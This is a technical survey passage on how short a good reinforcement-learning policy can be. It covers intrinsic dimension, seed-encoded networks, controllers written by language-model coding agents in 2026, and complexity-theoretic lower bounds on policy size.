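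*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* gives a way to estimate how short a description of a near-optimal network can be. The network's weights are set to θ₀ + Pz, where the starting weights θ₀ and the matrix P are random and stay fixed. Training changes only z, a list of d numbers. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which the network reaches 90% of the performance of an ordinary one. The d numbers, the random seeds for θ₀ and P, and the code together describe the network fully.

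| Task | Weights in the network | Intrinsic dimension | Storage at 32 bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 562 | 4 | 16 bytes |
| Humanoid | 166,673 | 700 | 2.8 kB |
| Pong, from screen pixels | 1,005,974 | 6,000 | 24 kB |

Li and colleagues describe the intrinsic dimension as an upper bound on description length and leave open how tight it is. One of their experiments suggests that the bound can be very loose. Their network needed 190,000 numbers to memorize random labels for 50,000 images of digits, which is about 122 bits per label at 32 bits per number. A random choice among ten digits contains only 3.3 bits, so the bound was more than 30 times too large.

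The result depends on both the tolerance and the language. Requiring the full performance of a well-tuned network could raise the dimension nearly to the number of weights. For digit recognition, the dimension was 750 in a fully connected network and 290 in a convolutional one, which is built to treat neighboring pixels as related. Scrambling the pixels in the same way in every image left the fully connected network's dimension at 750 but raised the convolutional network's to 1,400.

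The training algorithm matters too. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that training may fail to find a solution even when z has enough numbers for one to exist. In its experiments, deleting a network's smallest weights and retraining the rest often reached a low loss with fewer numbers than the random-matrix method needed.

*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such et al., 2017) reports even shorter descriptions, for Atari networks with over four million weights. Its genetic algorithm starts with random networks, keeps the best, adds random noise to all the weights in copies of them, and repeats. A 28-bit seed determines each round of noise, so the list of seeds is enough to rebuild the final network. The lists were 8,000 to 50,000 times smaller than the networks, or roughly 300 bytes to 2 kB. The method can't compress a network trained in another way.

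On 13 games, these networks did about as well overall as those of three leading algorithms of the time. Their results relative to the DQN algorithm varied widely. They scored 4,536 on Frostbite, where DQN scored 797, and 798 on Seaquest, where DQN scored 5,861. Some policies needed only one seed. In under an hour, random guessing found a Frostbite network that builds an igloo in the right order and then enters it. Its median score over 200 new episodes was 3,170, so a 28-bit seed and a generator are enough to specify a policy that beats DQN's average.

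A description this short doesn't make the policy easy to verify. The program still has to rebuild four million weights and run the network, and a verifier has to reason about all of those weights. Ruling out the fourth explanation for a task therefore doesn't guarantee that the task has a policy a verifier can handle.

### Random guessing near a pretrained model

Gan and Isola (2026) later applied random guessing to large language models in *Neural Thickets*. They add small random changes to a pretrained model's weights, score each version on a small set of problems, keep the best versions, and combine their answers by vote. Such changes almost never help small models, but the share that improves a given task rises with model size, and in large models it is high enough for guessing to compete with standard training methods. In one experiment they drew 5,000 versions, so it takes about 12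 bits to index one version and about 600 bits to index an ensemble of 50.

But the generator now includes the pretrained model, which takes up gigabytes. The 600 bits measure how much a specialist adds to a model that someone already has, so they are a poor measure of the total length of the specialist's policy.

How much the weight changes themselves contribute is disputed. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed random bias to the model's output scores, which matches and sometimes exceeds the gains from changing the weights. The paper attributes much of the benefit to varied outputs, selection and voting, but does not rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the search with 300 weight changes per model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics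 problems, and retests the best 20 on new problems. At least one still helped in 12 of 18 models, but on average only about a fifth of the 20 did. An index is therefore evidence for a short description only if the chosen version also succeeds on new tests.

### Other measures of simplicity

Program length is hard to estimate, so researchers often train agents to be simple by other measures. One is the mutual information between state and action, which is how many bits the state reveals about the action on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, by Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, instead measures how well a sequence of actions compresses. One of the paper's agents loses some reward for every extra bit that the file-compression program LZ4 needs to store the agent's next action. On eight simulated control tasks, this agent learned at least as well as SAC and often faster.

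The roads from earlier show how these measures differ from program length. When left and right turns are equally common, the mutual information between the distance driven and each action is one bit, whether the turns alternate or come from 1,000 coin tosses. The shortest program has a few dozen bits for the alternating road and about 1,000 for the random one. LZ4 can distinguish these two roads, but it finds no pattern in turns that follow the digits of π, even though a short program produces them.

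*Policy Information Capacity* (2021) measures a task, rather than a single policy, by the mutual information between a policy's parameters and its return. A high value means the choice of parameters strongly affects the return. The measure helps predict how easily learning will succeed, but it does not show how long a good policy has to be.

The title of *Minimum Description Length Control* (Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues, 2023) suggests the quantity K, but the paper has a different purpose. Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation minimizes the combined length of the explanation and the data encoded with its help. The paper applies this principle to an agent that faces many tasks. The agent learns what the tasks have in common and distills it into a simpler representation, which speeds up learning on new tasks.

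*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a design of this kind with two networks. A control network learns to earn reward, with a penalty for straying from a default network. The default network learns to copy the control network, with a penalty on the number of bits its weights need. The default therefore keeps behaviors that are useful enough to justify the bits needed to store them, and the control network adds what the current task requires. Both penalties measure length within a fixed network design and against a changing default, so they don't estimate the length of the shortest program for any single task.

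## Searching for programs directly

In 2026 several groups had language models write controllers in ordinary Python and improve them by trial and error, with no neural controller to copy. If such a program is short and succeeds on a task where distillation failed, the task itself did not cause the failure.

### An agent that keeps editing its controller

Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, gave the job to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A coding agent is a language model (here GPT-5.4) that can edit files, run programs and read the results. Weng ruled out neural networks and had the agent work in a loop:

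1. Try out actions and record what they do.
2. Write code that extracts the state, such as the positions of a ball and a paddle.
3. Write a policy and run full episodes.
4. Log the scores and inspect videos and traces of the failures.
5. Edit the policy, simplify it, check that the score has not dropped, and go back to step 3.

In the Atari game Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent compared screen images with the console's 128 bytes of memory to find which bytes hold the positions of the ball and paddle. Its first policy moved the paddle to where the ball would land and scored 99. A later version stalled at 387 because the ball entered a loop that hit no more bricks. The agent added a rule that shifts the paddle's target by a few pixels after a long spell without reward, raising the score to 507. Aiming three steps ahead of fast, low balls raised it to 839.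 Finally, the agent changed the policy for late in the game to phase out the shift as the ball comes close and correct for the paddle's delay. This version scored 864, the maximum, in all three test episodes.

Geometry alone was not enough for Ant, the simulated four-legged robot. The agent wrote a gait in which the joints follow repeating waves, with left and right legs out of step, and a feedback formula pulls each joint toward its target angle. This gait had an average score of 2,292. Adding steering corrections and more waves raised the average to 3,162, and a broad search over the gait's parameters did not reliably improve on that.

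The agent then added planning to the gait. At every step, the program simulates dozens of small changes to its next few actions in a copy of the physics simulator, then carries out the first action of the best sequence. Planning nearly doubled the average score over five episodes, to 6,005. On HalfCheetah, a program that also combines gait rules with online planning averaged 11,837 over five episodes.

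The method did worst on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player must cross dangerous rooms to collect keys. The best run scored 400 by playing back 86 fixed macro-actions (short sequences of button presses) with essentially no reaction to the screen. Such a recording works only if the game unfolds the same way every time, and a longer route needs a longer recording.

Weng also ran the agent 342 times across all 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark, without human hints. Scores on this benchmark are usually scaled so that random play is 0 and a human player is 1. After nearly ten million steps, the programs that read the screen had a median score of 0.81, compared with 0.88 and 0.92 for two implementations of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent's programs came close to ordinary networks on the typical game, although PPO was far ahead on some, including Atlantis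 and RoadRunner.

### Feedback formulas for fluids

Weng's planning programs need a simulator at run time. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) did not allow this in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*. Their 13 simulated tasks include reducing the drag on a cylinder, smoothing a falling liquid film and calming a sloshing tank. The coding agent, mainly Codex with GPT-5.5, had the same number of simulation steps as the reinforcement learning algorithms. It could not load or train networks, read the simulator's hidden state or copy the simulator to look ahead.

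The programs beat the best of three reinforcement learning algorithms on eight tasks, tied on two and lost on three. In a turbulent channel, the program cut drag by almost 40%, compared with about 30% for the best network. The program applies the same formula at every point of both walls, with two gains, a smoothing step and a cap on the action.

The falling-film controller is a good example of how short these programs can be. Five jets push on a film of liquid, and each jet has sensors upstream. From each jet's readings the program computes four numbers:

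- μ, the average deviation from the normal flow rate
- s, the difference between the last and first readings
- κ, the curvature of the profile
- ℓ, the deviation at the last sensor

It combines them into one signal,

σ = μ − 0.58s + 0.92κ − 0.23ℓ,

and pushes against this signal with a gain of 0.35 after a delay of 11 steps, which is roughly how long the wave takes to travel from the sensors to the jet. The rest is a small bias, a slight reduction in gain from jet to jet, a threshold below which the jets do nothing, and smoothing over time. The whole policy has nine tuned constants and a short memory. Garnier and colleagues then moved it to a film with ten jets. After changing four of the constants and searching for about 500 more episodes, the agent had a program that beat the best network there too.

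How well the search works depends heavily on the model. On seven of the tasks, Garnier and colleagues gave four agents the same instructions and budget. The average score, where 1 matches the best network, was 1.13 for Codex and 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro. Every agent could have written any of these programs, so the difference comes entirely from how well each one searched.

### Features from a language model, weights from random search

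A language model is good at choosing what a controller should compute and less good at setting dozens of numbers. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, therefore split the two jobs for simulated robots. Their policy is

action = clip(W φ(o, t)),

where o is the observation, t is the time step, φ is a list of 14 features and W is a matrix of weights. The clip function keeps each motor command within its limits. The method has four steps:

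1. Run the robot with random actions, and show the language model 40 of the recorded transitions.
2. Have the model write code for 14 features, such as the body's tilt, its forward speed or a sine wave that keeps time.
3. Fit W to the return by augmented random search, the method that Mania and colleagues used for linear policies.
4. Repeat for six feature lists and keep the best controller.

The model (Claude Opus 4.8) gets no feedback on how well its features perform. The HalfCheetah controller has 84 weights, plus a running mean and variance for each feature. It scored 3,959 and ran 213 meters in 1,000 steps.

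For Atari, the model (Claude Haiku 4.5) writes the whole program and revises it after each of 20 episodes. A separate tool gives the program a list of the objects on screen. On Pong, the first controllers steered the paddle toward the ball's current height and arrived late. After one such game ended at −8, the model changed the target to where the ball would be five steps later, and the next episode ended at +18, out of a possible 21. The programs scored higher than PPO networks trained for 20 million steps on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, and lower on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Most revisions did not help. Across all Atari runs, 72% of episodes scored below the best program found so far.

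### Reading the simulator's source code

The models that wrote these programs did not have access to the rules that generate the next state, except where Weng's planner called the simulator. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the agent those rules. Codex with GPT-6 Astra read each environment's source code, wrote a policy and revised it using the results of test episodes. It could run at most 1,600 episodes per scenario, and the finished program received only the observations available to the networks. Model fees averaged between about $1 and $26 per scenario.

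The 16 scenarios cover battles in StarCraft II, teams of simple agents, grid mazes, and landing and walking tasks. The programs beat the standard model-free algorithm, which learns without a model of the environment, in 15 of the 16 scenarios. They often needed far less experience. In a maze with a locked door, they passed an 80% success rate after 1,789 steps on average, while DreamerV3, which learns its own model of the environment, needed 400,000.

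When Zhang and colleagues withheld the source code, scores fell in only eight of 16 scenarios, rose in three and stayed the same in five. The code helped in a maze of four rooms, where the agent read that each inner wall has exactly one opening. A policy that has seen the opening can then treat the rest of that wall as solid without looking. Policies written with and without the code always reached the goal, but those written with it took 28 actions on average and the others took 34.

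The results were worse when the agent could not run the environment and had only recordings of earlier behavior. On a scale where 0 is random and 100 is an expert, the programs averaged 59.9 on simulated running and walking robots, while CQL, a neural method designed for recorded data, averaged 80.6. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, the programs scored 17.4 and a network trained by plain behavior cloning scored 34.8. The programs did much better on mazes, where the agent could work out a route and a braking rule from the source code.

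On the robots, the agent had largely gone back to imitation. Its instructions prohibited neural networks but allowed other kinds of fitting, so it fitted regressions that predict the recorded action from the state. On one Walker2d data set, it chose the regression with the lowest error in states from which the recorded robot had gone on to do well. This regression matched the recorded actions better in those states, but as a controller it lasted only 186 of 1,000 steps on average and moved backward in at least 67 of 100 episodes. As with other copies, closer agreement with the recorded actions did not guarantee that the controller could walk.

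Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, found a similar divide. They gave Gemini 3 Pro Python code for the states, actions and reward but no information about how actions change the state. In each round it wrote ten policies, and the best one went into its next prompt along with a written reflection. Gemini matched or beat the best reinforcement learning algorithm in 15 of 19 environments but did worse on the simulated robots, where each action is a set of joint torques. In every task with robot arms that accept hand movements as actions, it needed fewer episodes than the reinforcement learning networks. The programs were mostly proportional controllers, which use only the first term of a PID formula.

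### Repeating the search

*EliteTable* (Farmer, 2026) runs ten independent searches on each of six tasks, since a single search may succeed by luck. In each search, the language model gpt-oss-120b writes 50 programs per generation for ten generations. After the first generation, it works from a table of the ten best programs so far, writing new programs, editing old ones or combining several. Each program's score is its average over ten fixed episodes, and after the search Farmer tests the winning programs on 100 new episodes. The median final scores were 500 on CartPole, −107 on MountainCar, −102 on Acrobot and 214 on LunarLander. Two harder tasks remained far from solved. BipedalWalker reached −8, where 300 counts as solved, and a racing game controlled from screen pixels reached 692 out of a target of 900.

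In *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026), the "teacher" is a language model that proposes code, not a trained neural controller. The paper compares ten language models on 27 tasks, starting from simple programs with an average score of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best model reached 0.728, against 0.656 for PPO. On the 16 tasks with continuous actions, the gap was smaller, at 0.633 to 0.603. The PPO networks were small, with one training run of at most a million steps per task.

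The weakest of the ten models reached 0.443. With the model fixed, scores ranged from 0.466 to 0.722 depending on the software that managed its tools. As in the fluid tasks, the language and the tasks stayed the same, so these differences come from the search. Zheng and colleagues also found that successful edits to a program's structure brought a median of 9.3% of the run's total improvement, compared with 1.4% for successful edits that changed only numbers. This suggests a weakness in the robot version of Code to Control, which never revises a feature list after seeing its score.

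### HalfCheetah and Walker2d side by side

Ringer and Tokic's copied trees lost the most performance on two robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. For these robots, the table compares the trees with the programs written by language models and with two kinds of policy from earlier sections, which random search or gradient training found without a teacher.

| Policy | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Simulator needed at run time |
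|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 8,898 | 3,917 | No |
| Tree copied from it, up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 1,815 | No |
| Reactive program, 14 written features | 3,959 | 1,389 | No |
| Linear policy, random search | 5,024 | 4,205 | No |
| Tree trained on return, up to 64 linear leaves | 10,773 | 5,178 | No |
| Program with online planning | 11,837 | None reported | Yes |

The rows come from studies that used different versions of the simulated robots and averaged results differently. Only the copied tree depends on the teacher in the first row, and it would have been different with another teacher. Differences of a few hundred points therefore mean little.

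The reactive programs still scored below the copied trees on both robots. A linear policy, which is itself a very short Python program, earned more than the reactive program on both tasks, although the same search algorithm fitted the numbers in both. The low scores therefore do not show that short programs are a poor language for running. The features are a likely reason for the gap. In the published HalfCheetah controller, one feature sums the three joint angles of the back leg, another sums those of the front leg, and two more sum the joint speeds. No choice of weights can then make the controller respond to one back joint separately, as a linear policy on the raw readings can. The language model restricted the student class before the random search began, and six attempts left few chances to correct this.

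The planning program is the only program written by a language model that beat the neural teacher on HalfCheetah. Its perfect simulator is not enough to explain this, because a planner quoted by Ahmed and colleagues also used the true simulator and earned only 893. Weng's program starts from a gait that already runs and searches only for corrections to it, so the gait rules and the planning probably both matter. Weng did not report the HalfCheetah score without planning, but on Ant the gait alone earned 3,162. The tables have no result for a short reactive program that a language model wrote with many attempts and feedback.

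### What to count in a program's length

A short listing can depend on much that it doesn't include. The measure K from the previous section covers the complete program in a stated language, so anything the program calls must be part of the program or the language.

| Controller | What the listing contains | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah with planning | Gait rules and a planner | A physics engine and a model of the robot |
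| Pong | Two comparisons | A tool that finds the ball and paddle |
| HalfCheetah from recordings | A regression formula | Data from 10,000 recorded transitions |
| Cylinder with jets | A feedback formula | One fitted weight per sensor reading |
| Oscillator in a fluid | A rule that joins points | 18 stored values, fixed in advance |
| Montezuma's Revenge | A playback loop | 86 macro-actions |

**Simulators.** The physics engine is the largest item in the table, and counting it as part of the language hides its length without reducing it. Planning must also fit within the time limit t. One early version for Ant tried 48 sequences of eight steps each, or up to 384 simulated steps per action.

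The 106,300 steps that Weng reports for Ant leave out the steps simulated for planning. Five episodes of 1,000 steps with that version require nearly two million simulated planning steps, but Weng's log adds only 5,000 steps for them. The planner also uses an exact simulation of the test environment, which no real robot has.

**Stored data.** Zhang and colleagues report a HalfCheetah controller built from 1% of a data set. This is good evidence that the method needs little data, but the policy may still be long, because kernel regression predicts an action by comparing the current state with the stored ones. If it keeps all 10,000 transitions, with 17 readings and six motor commands each, it stores 230,000 numbers. Its normalized score of 41 corresponds to a return of about 4,800. The linear policy in the previous table earned 5,024 with 108 numbers.

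This controller is also a copy. The recordings it imitates come from a partly trained neural controller that earned about the same average score. The copy therefore belongs with the distilled students, even though a language model chose the copying method.

Whether to count the object detector depends on the comparison. The Atari trees of Kohler and colleagues also received object coordinates, so the detector does not favor either side there. It does count when the claim is that a program plays from the screen. Weng's agent adapted its Breakout policy to read the image instead of the console's memory by writing a detector that finds the paddle, ball and bricks by color. This version also reached 864, so a short detector can be enough for a game with simple graphics. Weng doubts that an agent could do the same for ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, without a network.

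Two of the fluid controllers are fixed schedules that do not use their sensors. One switches between two wall movements every 42 steps, and the other follows a curve through 18 stored values. Both are valid short policies for those benchmarks, and their lengths are easy to count. But like the sine-wave gaits, they cannot correct a disturbance, so their scores measure performance on a typical benchmark episode better than they measure success at the underlying control problem.

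### Test seeds, survival bonuses and prior knowledge

A search that tests hundreds of programs on the same few episodes may pick one that suits only those episodes. This happened on Acrobot, where the controller swings up a two-link pendulum. In six of Farmer's ten searches, scores rose during the search, but the final winner did worse on new episodes than the first generation's winner. The median change was a loss of 6 points, with scores around −100. On MountainCar, LunarLander, BipedalWalker and the racing game, all ten searches also improved on new episodes, by a median of 189 points on LunarLander. Tuning to particular episodes cannot account for gains of that size.

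Some of the other scores are more exposed to this problem. Ahmed and colleagues report the best episode in each run of 20 for Atari, so their Pong score of +18 comes from one game. Zhang and colleagues selected the program that scored best over 100 validation episodes and then reported that same score, which biases it slightly upward. Luck cannot explain the largest margins, such as a 100% win rate against 6% on one StarCraft map.

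Survival bonuses distort the robot scores more. Walker2d gives the robot 1 point for every step it stays upright, plus its forward speed in meters per second. The reactive program moved 3.1 meters in 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds, an average of 0.39 meters per second, so about 390 of its 1,389 points came from moving forward and the other 1,000 from staying upright. The copied tree scored 1,815, of which at most 1,000 can be bonus, so it got at least 815 points from moving forward, more than twice as many as the program.

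The Hopper program moved 1.5 meters and earned 1,155, again mostly for staying upright. The Ant program earned 1,004, about what a motionless robot would collect. The Humanoid program ended 0.44 meters behind its starting point. It earned 512 points for survival at 5 points per step, which means it fell after about 100 steps, and deductions brought its total down to 473. These four scores are poor evidence of walking. HalfCheetah and Swimmer have no survival bonus, and their programs moved forward steadily.

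The comparisons also depend on how good the networks were. On BipedalWalker, the program scored 296. PPO scored 209 in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but the 32-neuron networks of Orfanos and Lelis scored 301, so the program beat a weak baseline and roughly tied a good one. On the hardcore version, which adds obstacles, the program scored −13 and PPO scored −96, but neither came close to walking the course.

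Language models were also trained on a lot of text about these benchmarks. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found that one program contained the layout of a published maze, so they replaced the maze with one of their own. They also made random grid worlds that could not have been in the training data. On these, the programs matched the best reinforcement learning algorithm, often by running a standard planning algorithm inside the policy, but both methods failed on two of the five grids. Prior knowledge makes it harder to predict how well the search will do on a new task, but the upper bound on program length still holds as long as the count includes any map the program contains.

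### Where distillation and direct search meet

None of the 2026 studies above copies a trained network into a program and then searches for a program directly, with the same inputs, language and size limit. The nearest comparisons combine results from separate papers:

- **HalfCheetah.** The planning program earned more than twice as much as the copied tree, but it had a simulator and the tree did not.
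- **Pong.** The program of Ahmed and colleagues moves up or down by comparing the paddle's height with 5 steps of predicted ball movement, which an oblique tree could express with two tests, plus a check that the ball is visible. VIPER's copied tree needed 769 nodes, though it played perfectly and could test only one reading at a time.
- **LunarLander with continuous thrust.** The program that Codex wrote from the source code earned 290, and the copied tree of Ringer and Tokic earned 236. The tree's teacher earned 262, so the tree had not failed badly, and the program had the advantage of a stronger author.
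- **Acrobot, MountainCar and ordinary LunarLander.** Copied trees earned −86, −102 and 233. Farmer's programs earned −102, −107 and 214, so here copying did slightly better than a search with a modest language model.

Direct search solved a memory maze for which the neural networks tested would have been poor teachers. The agent must remember an object it saw at the start and choose the matching one at the end of a corridor. Zhang and colleagues found that DQN succeeded in 22% of episodes and that DreamerV3 never reached 80% in three runs of ten million steps. The programs found by search always succeeded, using a rule that stores the object. Nobody tried distilling either network, and a better-trained network might have solved the maze.

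The strongest matched evidence still comes from trees, not language models. In Orfanos and Lelis's comparison, the HalfCheetah tree trained on return got three times the return of the copied tree in the same language. An equivalent test for programs written by language models would give the agent and the copying algorithm the same observations, subset of Python and size limit, without a simulator or stored recordings. It would score the winners on episodes that neither had used.

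## Tasks whose good policies are provably large

A failed search cannot show that a task has no short good policy. That takes a proof that every good policy is long.

Nearly every road with 1,000 random turns needs a program of at least 990 bits to make every turn correctly, since there are 2^1,000 such roads but fewer than 2^990 shorter programs. This is expected, because describing such a road also takes 1,000 bits. More surprisingly, some tasks with short descriptions seem to have no short good policy. This can happen only under a time limit, because without one, a planner with a simulator of the task is a short near-optimal policy.

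### Circuits stand in for every fast policy

A Boolean circuit combines input bits through AND, OR and NOT gates, and its size is the number of gates. Theorists prove lower bounds for circuits because a circuit can reproduce any other fast policy. A decision tree can be converted into a circuit with a few gates for each bit of each threshold, and a neural network into one that performs the same additions and multiplications. A program of k bits that stops within t steps can be converted into a circuit whose size is at most polynomial in k and t, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of them. So if no small circuit computes a good policy for a task, no small tree, small network or short, fast program does either.

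P/poly is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One PSPACE problem is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Most complexity theorists believe that some PSPACE problems lie outside P/poly, but nobody has proved it.

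### The policy as prover

*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) shows that if PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, as believed, there is a family of compactly described tasks in which small circuits earn almost nothing. For any polynomial limit on circuit size and any polynomial p, there are infinitely many task sizes n at which no circuit within the limit computes a policy that earns more than 1/p(n) of the optimal return.

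The construction uses a game between two players, Arthur and Merlin. Arthur is a fast program that can toss coins, and Merlin has unlimited computing power. Merlin tries to convince Arthur that the answer to some question is yes. Arthur sends random challenges, Merlin replies, and Arthur finally accepts or rejects. If the answer is yes, Merlin can always make Arthur accept, and if it is no, Arthur almost certainly rejects, whatever Merlin replies. A theorem from around 1990 shows that every problem in PSPACE has such a game.

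Allender and colleagues turn the game into a control task:

1. The state is a complete snapshot of Arthur's computation, written as a list of bits. The start state contains the question.
2. When it is Merlin's turn, the controller's action, 0 or 1, is the next bit that Merlin sends.
3. When Arthur tosses a coin, the result is random and the action has no effect.
4. At every other step, Arthur's program advances by one step, again whatever the action.
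5. The reward is 1 if Arthur accepts and 0 otherwise.

The policy plays Merlin, and its expected return is the probability that Arthur accepts. The task has a short description because each bit of the next snapshot depends on only a few bits of the current one.

Suppose that a small circuit computes a policy that always earns at least 1% of the optimal return. We could then answer the original question by simulating the game 1,000 times with the circuit as Merlin and answering yes if Arthur ever accepts. If the true answer is yes, Arthur accepts in each game with probability at least 0.01, so he rejects in all 1,000 with probability at most 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the true answer is no, Arthur is very unlikely to accept in any of the 1,000 games. The simulation fits into a circuit of polynomial size, and a standard argument removes the coin tosses. The problem would then be in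 P/poly, but the construction started from a problem outside P/poly.

This rules out any small good policy, so it is a stronger statement than the hardness of finding small trees, which leaves open that a small tree exists. Memory does not help, because the simulation can also track the policy's memory. Planning in polynomial time does not help either, because such a planner can be written as a small circuit.

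The theorem is limited to the worst case. It requires the policy to do well on every question of length n, and a small circuit might still handle most of them. Allender and colleagues reply that one can choose the problem so that every small circuit does badly on a non-negligible share of inputs. The theorem also gives no number for any particular size, so an engineer cannot use it to determine whether a task with 17 state variables needs a large policy.

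### Betting on a formula

Liberatore (2004), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, reached a related result with a task based on 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which names three variables or their negations, and an assignment of true and false satisfies the formula if it makes at least one entry in every clause true. With n variables, the task has three stages:

1. The environment writes a random formula with 8n³ clauses into the state, one entry at a time.
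2. The controller bets that the formula is satisfiable or that it is unsatisfiable.
3. The environment draws a random truth value for each variable.

Betting "unsatisfiable" always gives a reward of 2. Betting "satisfiable" gives 2^(n+1) if the random assignment to the n variables satisfies the formula and 1 otherwise. With three variables, there are eight assignments and the larger reward is 16. If just one assignment satisfies the formula, betting "satisfiable" gives 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 16 = 2.875 on average. If none does, it gives 1. The optimal policy therefore bets "satisfiable" exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

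The task depends only on n, so a single policy has to decide every formula with n variables. If such tasks always had optimal policies of polynomial size, NP would be in P/poly, and the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever harder problem classes above NP, would collapse to its second level. Most theorists consider that collapse unlikely.

Liberatore's theorem applies only to exactly optimal policies, and in this task the difficulty disappears if a policy may fall slightly short of the optimum. A fixed assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8. With three variables the formula has 216 clauses, so an assignment satisfies all of them with a probability of about 3 × 10^−13. Satisfiable formulas therefore almost never come up, and the policy that always bets "unsatisfiable" falls short of the optimum by less than 10^−11. The result of Allender and colleagues holds even for policies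 that earn only a small fraction of the optimum.

### The assumptions after autumn 2026

AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but the assumptions behind both theorems still stand. Liberatore assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly. Allender and colleagues assume that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, which is a safer assumption because PSPACE contains NP.

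The October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis affects neither. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the new algorithm solves 3-SAT in time with main factor 2^(c·n log log n/√(log n)) for a constant c, which is less than exponential but far more than polynomial. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, so it changes nothing for inputs that fit into a computer.

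In November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof does not imply even the matching statement about Boolean circuits. That statement is weaker than Liberatore's assumption, so the proof does not establish that assumption either. Fortnow also notes in *Open No More* (2026) that none of the 372 open problems OpenAI reported solving in early October brings P versus NP closer to being resolved.

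P versus NP was still open on December 3, when Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that neither people nor machines would settle it soon, though similar forecasts have often been wrong this year. A proof that NP is not contained in P/poly, which is the expected result, would make both theorems unconditional, and only a proof that NP is contained in P/poly would undermine Liberatore's.

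### A policy that reads one binary digit

Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound without any unproven assumption, but for a narrower set of policies. Their state is a single number s between 0 and 1. A whole number H sets how far ahead rewards matter, through the discount factor 1 − 1/H. There are two actions:

- Action 0 doubles s and drops the whole-number part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4.
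- Action 1 does the same and also adds 2^−H, again dropping any whole-number part.

The reward is 1 whenever s is at least 1/2, and action 1 carries a small penalty. For each action, the next state is a piecewise linear function of s with at most three pieces.

In binary, doubling s shifts its digits one place to the left, and the reward is the first digit. Action 1 adds 1 to the Hth digit of the next state, and that digit reaches the front H steps after the action. The optimal policy therefore takes action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 of the current state is 0, which turns that 0 into a 1 before it reaches the front.

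For H = 10, the discount factor is 0.9 and the policy depends on the 11th digit. That digit changes every 1/2,048, so the policy has 2^11 = 2,048 pieces, and an axis-aligned tree needs 2,048 leaves to represent it. Dong and colleagues also prove that any piecewise-linear policy that earns 92% of the optimal return needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A network with a fixed number of layers and a width polynomial in H cannot have that many.

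Here too, the required tree size depends on the tolerance. For H = 10, the optimal policy earns about 3.26 from the first ten steps, when the leading digits are still random, and 3.49 from all later steps, when every leading digit is a 1. Subtracting 0.39 in fees leaves 6.36. A tree with one leaf that always takes action 0 incurs no fees and earns 5.00, or 79% of the optimum. The exponential bound therefore applies if the tree must earn 92% of the optimum, but not if 75% is enough. The bound also contains an unspecified constant, so it does not give the number of leaves needed at H = 10.

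In another language the whole difficulty disappears. Dong and colleagues define the kth binary digit of s as the whole-number part of 2^k × s, modulo 2. For H = 10, the optimal policy is therefore:

take action 1 if floor(2,048 × s) is even, and action 0 otherwise.

At s = 0.3, the product is 614.4 and its whole-number part is even, so the controller takes action 1. At s = 0.3005, the product is 615.4 and its whole-number part is odd, so the controller takes action 0. For a larger H, only the constant changes. The exponential lower bound therefore limits what trees, shallow networks and other piecewise-linear functions with few pieces can represent, but the task has a very short policy in any language with a floor operation.

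Deep networks also escape the bound, because a network with L layers of d neurons can have up to (d + 1)^L pieces, a limit that grows exponentially with depth. Dong and colleagues tried a deep design that imitates planning steps and found it hard to train even on a toy task.

### Models, policies and value functions

Some later results show that a task's value function, which gives the best return available from each state, can be complicated even when the task's rules are simple. Distillation copies a policy, so these results limit the student only if the policy is complicated too.

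*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes a task whose state is a row of n bits. Each action flips two bits, and the only reward is for having all bits at 0. Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute the next state and the reward, but not the optimal value. The reward is reachable only if the number of 1s is even, and a classic theorem shows, without any unproven assumption, that such circuits cannot determine whether it is.

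A good policy for this task is still trivial. It flips the first two 1s and does nothing once all bits are 0. If the number of 1s is odd, no policy can get any reward, so the choice of action doesn't matter. A neural teacher that learns values would have to represent a harder function than a student that copies its actions. An ordinary program can also compute the value easily by counting the 1s in a loop.

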